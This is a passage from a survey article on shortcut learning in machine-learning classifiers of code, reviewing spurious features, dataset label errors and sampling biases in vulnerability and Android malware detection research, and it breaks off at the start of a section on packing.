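# Shortcut learning in neural classifiers of code: spurious features and the extraction of simple rules

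## What code classifiers do and what counts as a shortcut

A code classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a program as input and outputs a label, such as malicious or harmless, vulnerable or safe, or the name of the programmer who wrote it. Developers train it on labelled programs, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, and then test it on programs from the same collection that were held out of training. A high test score shows that the model has found some pattern that separates the classes, but not which one. If all the malicious programs in the collection were built with one compiler and all the harmless ones with others, a model that recognised only the compiler would score as well as one that recognised malicious behaviour, but it would miss malicious programs built with a different compiler.

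A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training and test data but fails when conditions change. Shortcuts are hard to spot in a neural network because its rule is stored in many numerical weights rather than in statements a person could read and check. Researchers therefore look for them indirectly, by auditing the data or by changing it and seeing how the score changes. Some also try to extract a short, readable rule from the network.

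### Three tasks

Malware detection means deciding whether a file is malicious. Static detectors examine the file without running it, while dynamic detectors run it in an isolated environment and record what it does. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest recent public collections, gathers 3,238,315 files that first reached the scanning service VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. It labels a file benign if none of the service's roughly 70 antivirus products flagged it on a later scan, and malicious if at least five unrelated products did. It leaves out files that meet neither condition. The label therefore records agreement among antivirus products, and a model trained on it can learn whatever makes those products flag a file, as well as what programs do.

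Vulnerability detection looks for exploitable flaws in software that was not written to do harm. The input is usually source code, often a single function. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes early systems that used recurrent and graph neural networks to predict whether code was vulnerable or what type of weakness it had. Large language models now do much of this work and can also describe the flaw in words.

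Authorship attribution assigns a piece of code to one programmer from a known set, and authorship verification checks whether a claimed author wrote it. Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026), in *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, mapped 47 studies from 2012 to 2025 and found that most address closed-world attribution, where the true author is always among the candidates. They also found that the field relies heavily on a few benchmark datasets, so any quirk of those datasets can affect many results.

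### What the model receives

The form in which a model receives a program limits which shortcuts the model can learn. End-to-end malware detectors take the raw bytes. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) describes how these networks turn each byte into a short vector, pass the vectors through layers that respond to local patterns, and output a probability. Nobody selects features for them, which saves labour and avoids extraction errors, but also means that any byte within the network's input window can influence the output.

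Other detectors use a table of extracted features. The current EMBER format reduces each Windows program to 2,568 numbers. Many come from categories that *RawMal-TF* (2025) lists for the earlier version: header fields, byte-value counts, section names and sizes, printable strings such as web addresses, and imported system functions. Joyce and colleagues added, among other things, 88 features for errors and warnings that occur when software tries to parse the file.

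The simplest input for source code is a sequence of tokens, which are the keywords, names and operators that make up the text. Program graphs represent relations between parts of the code instead of its linear text. An abstract syntax tree records how statements nest, a control-flow graph records the order in which they can run, and a data-flow graph links the places where a variable gets its value to those that use it. *VulTriage* (2026) treats the three as complementary views of the same code, and some detectors described in *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) combine control and data flow in a single dependency graph. Trees and graphs have been more popular than tokens in this field, and the literature review *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found the syntax tree alone in 26 papers.

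### Inside a Windows program

Windows stores programs in Portable Executable (PE) files. Each file begins with a DOS header, which is kept only for backward compatibility and has no bearing on how the program is built. The PE header and the so-called optional header follow, with the information Windows needs to load the program. A section table then gives the location of each section. The section usually named ".text" holds the compiled code, and others hold data and resources.

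Sections must start at fixed intervals, so the compiler allots more room than their contents need, which leaves unused "slack bytes" between sections. The format also allows extra data, called the overlay, after the last section. If the publisher has signed the program, the signing certificate sits in a table towards the end of the file. Many programs also contain an undocumented "Rich" header with details of the tools that compiled and linked them. That header is a clear example of an artifact, a trace left in the data by how someone collected, compiled, packed or labelled it.

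A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores it in memory when it runs. Software makers pack harmless programs to save space or protect them from copying, while malware makers do it to hinder analysis. A static detector can read the unpacking routine and a block of nearly random bytes, but not most of the program's own instructions. Joyce and colleagues could attach a packer's name to 99,235 of their malicious files. The true number of packed files is probably higher, since the tags depend on what antivirus products reported. If a collection's malicious files are packed more often than its harmless ones, packing predicts malice in that collection, regardless of what a program does once unpacked.

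### What a compiler ignores

Source text also contains material that has no effect on the running program. A C compiler discards comments and, with few exceptions, treats any run of spaces and line breaks as a single gap. In Python, indentation marks where a block begins and ends, so only part of the layout can change without affecting the program. A compiler needs variable names to tell one variable from another, but renaming a variable consistently throughout a function does not change how the program behaves, so it is a behaviour-preserving edit.

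Researchers sometimes remove this material before training. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) removed comments and preprocessor directives from C and C++ functions on the ground that neither affects behaviour. This is true of comments but not of all directives, because a `#define` can substitute one piece of code for another before compilation. The paper also tested graphs without names or literal values to find out whether the structure of the code is enough to reveal a flaw.

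Authorship attribution relies on some features that are noise for vulnerability detection, such as comments. Whitespace, indentation and comment habits are among the standard features in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025). They are useful because a programmer's style shows most where the language leaves a free choice. Some of that style survives compilation, though attribution from compiled programs is less accurate.

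### Measuring a classifier

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and it misleads when one class is rare. In a set of 1,000 functions, 50 might be vulnerable, the 95-to-5 imbalance that *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* gives as an example. If a detector flags 60 functions and 30 of them are vulnerable, it has missed 20 vulnerable functions and correctly passed 920 safe ones.

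- Accuracy is (30 + 920) / 1,000, or 95%.
- Precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, is 30 / 60, or 50%.
- Recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags, is 30 / 50, or 60%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55.

A program that called every function safe would also reach 95% accuracy, with a recall of zero.

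Malware researchers often also report the false-positive rate, the share of harmless files that a detector flags. In the example it is 30 / 950, or about 3%. That is too high for an antivirus product. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. Their baseline, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, caught 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

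Some performance measures can hide a classifier's failure. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had initially missed, then tested their baseline classifier on these and the ordinary benign files. ROC AUC, the chance that a random malicious file ranks above a random benign one, fell only from 0.997 to 0.954. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is sensitive to false alarms when malware is rare, fell from 0.997 to 0.572.

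All these measures compare a model's answers with the labels. Fidelity, which matters for extracted rules, is how often a rule gives the same answer as the model it describes, even when that answer is wrong.

### Core and spurious features

A core feature bears on the task itself. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but carries no such information in use. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, make the distinction exact with conditional independence. Their own subject is the choice of optimisation algorithms, but nothing in the definition depends on it. Split the input into two parts, core and spurious, and let y be the label. The two parts deserve their names if both of these hold:

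- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core);
- in deployment, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core).

When the core feature is already known, the spurious feature still helps predict the training labels but doesn't help predict labels once the model is in use. Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on the spurious feature.

An invented example shows what this costs. Let the core feature be whether a C function copies input into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. Not every such function is vulnerable, because sometimes the code that calls it has already checked. Suppose that whoever built the dataset took most of the vulnerable functions from one project, and that this project puts a licence notice in a comment above each function. Among 400 functions that all copy without a check, the counts might be these:

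| | With the notice | Without the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 180 of 200 vulnerable | 60 of 200 vulnerable |
| Deployment | 120 of 200 vulnerable | 120 of 200 vulnerable |

In the training collection, 60% of functions with an unchecked copy are vulnerable, but the rate is 90% for those with the notice and 30% for those without it. In deployment, the rate is 60% with or without the notice. A model that flags only the functions with the notice is right on 320 of the 400 training functions, or 80%, while a model that ignores the notice and flags all 400 is right on 60%. In deployment, the first model's accuracy drops to 50% and the second's stays at 60%. A test set drawn from the original collection would have the same bias, so the model that does worse in deployment would score higher on it.

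Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) list three in use: a feature that fails when the data distribution shifts, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can overturn. Their own definition takes pairs of examples on which two features disagree and compares how many errors each feature leads the model to make. They prove that, under this definition, any model with less than perfect accuracy has some shortcut relative to the core feature. This makes the definition a little too broad to be useful in an audit, where the aim is to find out which shortcut a model uses and how much it matters.

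### Why training favours the easy feature

Standard training lowers the average error over all examples without distinguishing core features from spurious ones. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model will prioritize a spurious feature if it tracks the label closely and is easier to learn. Li and colleagues observed this with images of handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label. The network learned colour almost immediately and digit shape only later.

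In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a version of this for a small two-layer network. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it. (A comparable bug in code would be a function that takes a lock without releasing it, or releases one that it never took.) A third input agrees with the label nearly always. The network learns this third input first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples confidently, little error remains to push it towards the real rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and zero where it does not, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the real rule without the shortcut present. The proof assumes that exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare.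 LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule, without forgetting the shortcut, when exceptions remain a constant share of the examples.

The conditional-independence definition also fails to cover their setting. The two core inputs fully determine the label, so the third adds no information even in training, and Tanaka and colleagues' first condition fails. The network still relies on the third input. A feature can do damage because it is easier to learn than the core feature, even if it is no more informative. The looser wording at the start of the previous section covers this case.

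### Spurious by whose standard?

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine-learning researchers seldom use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on spurious correlations and found a causal account in only 12. Where the others included a reason for calling a correlation spurious, it was based on what the correlation does in practice. Bell and Wang sort these reasons into four frames. Generalizability (126 papers) means that a model should use correlations that hold on unseen data. Relevance (104) means that it should use those that bear on the task, harmfulness (80) means that it should avoid those that hurt people, and human-likeness (53) means that it should use those a person would use. Some papers fall under more than one frame.

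Each frame leaves something for the researcher to decide. No correlation holds in every setting, so a researcher who appeals to generalizability must name the settings that matter. Relevance depends on how the researcher describes the task. Comments, for example, are irrelevant to finding a flaw but relevant to finding an author. Using human-likeness as the test assumes that we know how people do the job and want a machine to do it the same way, which is doubtful where the aim is to outperform them. A correlation can also be stable and still do harm. In Bell and Wang's example, abusive posts often mention minority groups, so a model that uses this connection to detect abuse will also penalise innocent mentions.

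Whether a signing certificate counts as a shortcut depends on how shortcuts are defined. Authenticode, Microsoft's signing system, computes a short digest of the code and encrypts it with the publisher's private key. Anyone can then recompute the digest and check that it matches. A match is evidence of who published the code and that nobody has altered it since, but Microsoft acknowledges in *Introduction to Code Signing* that the system "cannot guarantee that signed code is safe to run". The EMBER2024 features include the number of certificates in a file, the date of the newest and whether it is self-signed, and certificate fields appear in decision trees that researchers have extracted from malware classifiers.

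If the task is to recognise harmful behaviour, the certificate is irrelevant and a model that relies on it has taken a shortcut. But a human analyst would rightly check who signed a suspicious file, since origin is real evidence about intent. Whether that evidence generalizes depends on how well publishers guard their keys. Microsoft warns in *Managing the Digital Signature or Code Signing Keys* that a thief could use a stolen key to sign malicious code in a legitimate publisher's name. *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* (Antipov, July 2026) linked 75 stolen signatures from the certificate authority DigiCert to a trojan dating from 2008. A detector might also harm small developers who never bought a certificate by flagging their harmless programs for the lack of one.

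Under the formal definition, the same feature can be spurious in one deployment and not in another. On a home computer with both signed and unsigned programs, a valid signature may well lower the odds that a file is malicious. In a company that already blocks unsigned software, every file that reaches the detector is signed, so a signature doesn't help separate malicious files from benign ones. A model that has learned to classify signed files as less likely to be malicious has learned a spurious feature for that setting.

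## Audits of vulnerability datasets and tests with simple baselines

In a dataset audit, researchers check the data for shortcuts before examining a network. They search for features that occur only, or almost only, in one class, such as a constant that appears in safe code and never in vulnerable code. They then train a model too simple to understand programs, such as one that only counts words, and compare its score with the network's. If the two scores are close, a high score on that dataset is not evidence that a model understands code.

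### The VulDeePecker data

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, audited the data behind VulDeePecker, a 2018 detector built on a recurrent neural network, which reads tokens one after another. The code comes from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known flaws, and from SARD, a collection of synthetic test programs. Arp and colleagues kept the snippets that concern buffer errors, where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for some data. Of these 39,757 snippets, 10,444 (26%) are labelled vulnerable.

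Reading a random subset by hand, they noticed that certain buffer sizes seemed to appear in only one class. They then counted the sizes of character arrays across the whole dataset:

| Buffer size | Times in safe snippets | Times in vulnerable snippets | Safe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 17 | 76% |
| 32 | 115 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 4,315 | 2,049 | 68% |
| 128 | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| 1,024 | 96 | 4 | 96% |

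Since 74% of all snippets are safe, a size of 3 is almost useless for predicting the label, and a size of 100 makes "vulnerable" slightly more likely. Sizes 32, 128 and 1,024 occur almost only in safe code, so a rule based on them would usually be right. But it would hardly ever apply, because these sizes occur 242 times in total in a dataset of nearly 40,000 snippets.

To see what the network had learned, Arp and colleagues trained VulDeePecker as its designers proposed, replacing variable names and numbers with generic tokens such as VAR0 and INT1 and cutting each snippet to 50 tokens. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the input tokens. For each training snippet, they kept the ten tokens with the highest scores. INT1 was among them in 70.8% of snippets, an opening bracket in 61.1% and an asterisk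 in 47.2%. The other most frequent tokens were INT2, INT0, `char`, a closing square bracket, a plus sign, VAR0 and a comma.

Brackets and commas are common in both classes, and the number tokens often stand for buffer sizes. Arp and colleagues concluded that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artifacts. This inference is the weakest step in the audit. Every number is replaced by a generic token, so the network cannot distinguish a buffer of 32 from one of 100 and cannot have learned that buffers of 32 are safe. The count of top-ten tokens also does not adjust for how common each token is. Brackets appear in nearly every line of C, so they have many chances to reach the top ten.

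The comparison with simple models is stronger evidence. Arp and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on 3-grams, or runs of three consecutive tokens. The model adds up a weight for each 3-gram it finds, so it cannot connect an array declared on one line with a copy several lines later. It had about 66,000 parameters, compared with 1.2 million in the VulDeePecker network. With both set to a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the linear model found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets and VulDeePecker found 81.8%. An ensemble of standard models, picked automatically by a software library, found 89.4%. All three had an ROC AUC between 0.982 and 0.986, so this measure did not show the difference.

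A model can therefore do very well on this dataset without tracing data through a program. Arp and colleagues infer that VulDeePecker probably doesn't trace data either and only combines indicative tokens. That is plausible, but the result does not show that every useful 3-gram is a spurious feature. Three tokens are enough to name a library function that copies text without checking its length, and a call to such a function is a core feature.

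The preprocessing also removes information needed to classify some snippets correctly. In an invented example, one program copies 80 characters into a buffer of 50 and another copies 80 characters into a buffer of 100. Only the first overflows, but the two can look the same once the preprocessing replaces the numbers with generic tokens. Cutting snippets to 50 tokens can also remove the line that sets a string's value and so determines its length. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* that detection becomes impossible in certain cases. A model that still gets such cases right must be guessing or using something other than the flaw. The audit doesn't report how many snippets are affected, so it is unknown how much of the score this explains.

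### Surveys of published work

Arp and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers, published over ten years at the four leading security conferences, for ten common errors, including spurious correlations. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disputes. Every paper had at least three of the errors. Spurious correlations were present in 20% of the papers, but the true share may be higher because the reviewers could not tell in some others, typically because nobody had tried to explain the model's decisions. In their own experiments, the team found the same problem outside vulnerability detection. An Android malware classifier had learned to recognize which app store a program came from, and authorship models relied on unused template code.

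The team then surveyed 135 authors of the 30 papers, and 49 replied, representing 13 papers. Their agreement with the findings averaged 63%. All accepted that their own paper might suffer from at least one of the errors, and they named 2.77 on average. They considered three of the ten errors easy to avoid, and spurious correlations were not among them.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 that involve language models. They judged 22 of them (31%) to be affected by spurious correlations, and only two of those 22 discussed the problem. The 31% does not show a rise from the earlier survey's 20%, because it includes 17 papers in which the reviewers thought the problem likely but had no explicit evidence, a category that the earlier survey did not use. They marked the problem as definitely present in four papers and partly present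 in one.

### Labels on the wrong function

A model can also score well by matching labels that are wrong. Several widely used datasets, including BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, are built from commits (recorded sets of changes to a project) that fixed vulnerabilities. They label the earlier version of every function changed in such a commit as vulnerable. But a commit that repairs one function often changes others that were not vulnerable, and these are then mislabeled.

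Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the fixes and vulnerability reports, and judged only 39 of the functions from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul to be vulnerable. Many of the others had been changed only to accommodate a fix elsewhere, for instance by passing an extra argument, and in some the only change was an added comment or removed whitespace. Devign finds its commits by searching their messages for security-related keywords, and this step accounted for 54% of its wrong labels.

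*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, October 2026) extended this kind of check from samples to whole datasets by running the code. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, rebuilt each program from before and after the fix, looked for an input that would trigger the flaw, and ran both versions. To confirm a label, the agent had to observe a real defect and trace it to the labelled function. To reject one, it had to run the disputed code under attack without causing a fault, and explain from the source code why the function was not responsible for the flaw. The audit covered all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets, including PrimeVul, a newer collection with stricter labelling rules.

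| Dataset | Functions labelled vulnerable | Confirmed | Rejected | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 10,900 | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92.2% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| All three | 35,849 | 57.2% | 19.0% | 23.8% |

One commit to the compression library zstd shows how the errors arise. It changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. In one, the commit added a missing buffer-size check, and the agent made the old version write past the buffer's end. In the other three, the commit only added lines that print debugging messages.

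The agent's verdicts match human ones about as well as human ones match each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.55 between the agent and Risse and colleagues on BigVul and 0.50 on DiverseVul. It was also 0.55 between Risse and colleagues and an earlier team of human reviewers. In 17 of the 21 disagreements on BigVul, the agent confirmed a function as vulnerable that Risse and colleagues had called secure. The agent accepts any real defect in the function, whereas Risse and colleagues asked whether the function was the source of the vulnerability that the commit fixed.

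Zhang and Chen then retested five detectors, trained on the original labels, against the corrected ones. F1 fell for all five, by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. The precision of LineVul, a detector built on a language model, dropped from 91% to 47% on BigVul. It was 76% when the corrected test set excluded the rejected functions. LineVul had thus flagged many functions that a security commit had touched and the original labels marked as vulnerable, but that showed no flaw when the agent attacked them.

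### Functions that cannot be judged alone

Even when its labels are correct, a dataset of single functions omits the code that calls each function and the settings used to build the program. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 88% use a model to decide from a single function whether it is vulnerable. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) explains that this approach is attractive because splitting commits into functions makes it feasible to label them automatically, and so to build large datasets.

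Risse and colleagues re-examined the 151 functions they had judged truly vulnerable and found none in which the flaw could be established from the function alone. One of their examples divides the size of an input by `num_splits`. The program crashes if `num_splits` is zero, but the function does not show whether any caller can pass a zero. In each dataset, 43% to 52% of cases depended on what another function does, and 40% to 47% on the arguments passed in. The few remaining cases depended on type declarations, global variables or the system the program runs on.

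They also tried the reverse with 90 functions labelled secure, 30 from each dataset. For 82, they could write a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable. For example, a function that uses a pointer without checking it is harmless only if every caller passes a valid one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a lower figure in *Graph Is the Verifier*. They gave a language model 138 vulnerable functions, each with a summary of its confirmed defect, and asked whether the function body was enough for a verdict. The model classified 99 of them (71.7%) as needing outside evidence, most often the code of a function they call. The two studies used different samples and different judges, so the gap between 72% and 100% is hard to interpret, but both figures are high enough to cast doubt on the single-function task.

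Risse and colleagues go further and argue that, with so little context, spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for high scores. This does not follow, because a function can contain real evidence of a vulnerability even when it is impossible to judge with certainty. Unchecked division, for example, is riskier than checked division, whatever the callers do, and a classifier that learned this would beat chance by using a core feature. Missing context limits how high a classifier can score without spurious features, but nobody has measured that limit.

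Some newer datasets supply the missing code. *SecVulEval* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to pick out the outside variables, functions and other symbols that each vulnerable function depends on. In a manual check of 100 samples, four had no context to find, and the model was about 83% accurate on the rest.

### How far word counts go

A score of 0.96 needs explaining if the function alone is seldom enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, only on how often each word occurs in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares its F1 with the best published result for each dataset. The last column gives the F1 of a program that flags every function, calculated from the share of functions labelled vulnerable.

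| Dataset | Best published F1 | Word counts | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Only the BigVul result is striking. A model that uses only word counts, ignoring word order, achieves most of the best published score on BigVul, which is also the dataset with the most rejected labels. On Devign, an F1 of 0.62 is unimpressive because nearly half the functions are labelled "vulnerable". Accuracy is more informative there. Word counts reach 63% and the best network reaches 68%, while labelling every function "safe" would give 52%. On DiverseVul, word counts are almost useless. Risse and colleagues suggest that this dataset may contain fewer spurious features, though a different simple model might still find some.

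A similar baseline on Devign scored lower when tested on a project absent from its training data. Chiu (2026), in *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, combined weighted token counts with five simple measurements, such as the number of lines and the depth of nesting. Devign contains functions from two projects, the video software FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. The model reached an F1 of 0.62 when the training and test sets each included functions from both projects, but 0.40 when it was trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU.

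The failure is clearer in average precision, which measures how well a model ranks vulnerable functions above safe ones. A random ranking scores roughly the share of vulnerable functions in the test set. On the mixed data the model scored 0.64, compared with 0.46 for a random ranking, but on QEMU it scored 0.44, compared with 0.43. What it had learned from FFmpeg was almost no help in QEMU, as expected of a shortcut. Chiu left comments in the token counts, which may partly explain the result. But the five measurements ignore comments, and a model using only those measurements did no better on QEMU.

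PrimeVul is a harder test, with cleaner labels and a test set drawn from later commits than the training set. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) described each of its functions by 23 counts, such as the numbers of loops, return statements and pointer operations. A classifier using only these counts reached an F1 of 0.203, compared with 0.207 for UniXcoder, the best of the five language models they trained for the task, and 0.044 for random guessing. The number of local variables alone gave more than 90% of the score achieved with all 23 counts.

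Such a count may not be a spurious feature, because a function with many variables tends to be long, and a long function has more room for mistakes in any project. But the result does show that these language models, all released before 2025, had no measurable advantage over counts of the code's parts.

### From an available shortcut to one in use

A simple baseline can show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a given network uses it, since two models can reach the same score for different reasons. A network could find flaws by tracking how data moves through the program, while a word-counting model finds the same flaws from the vocabulary of the code. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that the leading detectors rely on spurious features. A low baseline score does not rule out shortcut learning either, because a network may use a shortcut that the baseline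 was too simple to find.

Weissberg and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that the models use these counts. For each function in PrimeVul, they retrieved the commits just before and after it in the project's history and applied those changes. They then measured how well the change in the 23 counts predicted the change in a model's output. The counts explained 42% of the variation for UniXcoder, 38% for a similar model called PDBERT and 25% for LineVul. This is better evidence than matching scores, but real edits change more than one thing. A commit that adds a missing check makes the function both longer and safer, so either could explain a change in the model's output.

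For the two largest models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, with about seven billion parameters each, the counts explained almost nothing. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these models use other simple features outside the 23, because deeper analysis should have produced better scores. They infer this from the poor scores, without directly observing which features the models use.

Paired tests hold most shortcuts constant by giving the model a vulnerable function and its patched version, which usually share a project, an author and most of their words. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) lists several such benchmarks. On one of them, every model scored between 49% and 54%. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) traced such low scores to models that give both functions the same answer.

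A model may fail a pair because it relies on features that the patch leaves unchanged, or because it lacks the outside code that determines whether the function is vulnerable. In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested models on PrimeVul pairs in *Graph Is the Verifier*. The best general-purpose model in their comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, classified both functions correctly in 27.3% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. A much smaller model, which the team trained to look up callers, called functions and data flows, got 37.8% of pairs right.

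## Experiments that change a malware detector's training data

Researchers can test whether a detector depends on a shortcut by removing the shortcut from its training data. They keep the learning method fixed, change where or when the programs come from, and train again. Suppose a detector separates malware from harmless apps almost perfectly when the two come from different app stores, but does worse when they come from the same store. Because the method is the same, the difference in score must come from the data.

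Researchers can draw this conclusion without inspecting the model. But apps from another store or year differ in thousands of ways, so the experiment does not identify the feature responsible. The new samples may also be harder to classify, which would lower a model's score even if it used no shortcut. Some experiments rule out difficulty as the explanation by reversing the link between origin and label. A model that has learned the origin then gets most answers wrong, whereas difficulty alone should at worst reduce a model to guessing.

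### Malware from another app store

AndroZoo, a widely used collection of Android apps, held more than 11 million apps from 18 sources when Arp and colleagues examined it. About 80% of them came from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by ten antivirus products came from Chinese stores. A researcher who samples each class at random will therefore get most of the harmless apps from Google Play and most of the malware from Chinese stores.

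To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores. They then built a second dataset from the same harmless apps and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. They trained a linear support vector machine on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors, Drebin and OPSEQS. Drebin's features include the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. OPSEQS uses sequences of instructions.

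| | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Drebin, precision | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| Drebin, recall | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS, accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| OPSEQS, precision | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| OPSEQS, recall | 88.3% | 73.4% |

Accuracy barely changed because ten in every eleven apps are harmless, but recall fell more. With Drebin's features, the classifier missed 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese stores and 154 of every 1,000 from Google Play.

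The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app. It indicates where an app is sold, not what it does, and Arp and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned to distinguish between the stores. That probably explains part of the fall in recall, but the address cannot explain the even larger fall for OPSEQS, which does not use web addresses. Malware that has passed Google's checks may also be better disguised than malware in other stores. Arp and colleagues did not test the reverse combination, with harmless apps from Chinese stores, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to the shortcut.

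### Old malware and new apps

Dates cause a similar problem. Researchers can download current harmless apps at any time, but most public malware collections are not updated after release. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) lists six published detectors whose malware was older than their harmless apps. One used malware from 2011 to 2017 and harmless apps from 2020, and its reported accuracy was 99.5%.

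Liu and colleagues took 165,000 apps from AndroZoo, 33,000 of them malicious, with dates from 2010 to 2020. They rebuilt three detectors: Drebin, a neural network called XMal that uses 154 features, and an approach by Fan and colleagues that adds a separate explanation method to standard classifiers. They then trained and tested each detector on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, drawn from different years. These are the results for Drebin:

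| Malware from | Harmless apps from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

Drebin misclassified 5% to 8% of apps when the malware and harmless apps came from the same years, and less than 1% when they came from different years, whichever class was older. The other two detectors also scored above 98% with old malware and new harmless apps. When Liu and colleagues kept the malware from 2010 and replaced the harmless apps with ones from later years, one year at a time, scores tended to rise as the gap grew.

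Another experiment switched the ages of the malware and harmless apps between training and testing. Drebin was trained on old malware and new harmless apps, then tested on new malware and old harmless apps. It classified only 14.2% of the test apps correctly. When the training and test ages were swapped, it classified 9.7% correctly. Guessing would give 50%. Such low scores mean that the model relied mostly on features associated with an app's age, and so put apps in the wrong class once the ages switched.

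Drebin's model is linear, so it is easy to see how much each feature contributes to a verdict. Liu and colleagues compared the most influential features with Google's records of when Android gained or dropped them. A component for showing advertisements, added in 2013, was a strong sign of whichever class, malware or harmless, contained the new apps. The function `getDeviceId`, which returns a phone's unique identifier, was instead a sign of whichever class contained the old apps, because Google deprecated it in 2017, though it was only a slight sign when the old apps were the harmless ones. An analyst could easily have accepted this function as a core feature, since spyware has a reason to identify a phone.

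Features that Android gained during the decade give the clearest evidence of a sampling effect. When the malware was old and the harmless apps were new, at least one of these features ranked among the ten most influential for 90% of the harmless apps and 18% of the malware. When both classes came from 2018 to 2020, the shares fell to 11% and 14%. Features that Android dropped are harder to interpret, because they ranked in the top ten for 90% of malware and 37% of harmless apps even when both classes came from 2018 to 2020. Malware authors may keep using old functions for longer, in which case the sampling did not cause this difference.

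Deleting every feature with a known date would not solve the problem. In a run with malware from 2010 and harmless apps from 2020, only three of Drebin's ten strongest signs of a harmless app were on the list of later additions. The other seven had no known date, but they too mattered only when the harmless apps were recent.

Matching the dates of malicious and harmless apps does not guarantee that a detector relies on signs of malicious behaviour either. In *On Benign Features in Malware Detection*, Cao, Badihi and colleagues (2020) trained Drebin on apps from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on apps from 2018 and 2019, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps from each year. Its F1 was 0.96, but its classifications often depended on features typical of harmless apps rather than on signs of malice. One function for managing user accounts appeared in 50% of the harmless training apps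 and 2% of the malicious ones. Cao and colleagues attribute this to malware authors having no reason to build such conveniences. The lack of a convenience is not evidence of harm, even though this difference between the classes may last. The classes also differed in origin, because all the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malware came from VirusTotal.

### Does packed mean malicious?

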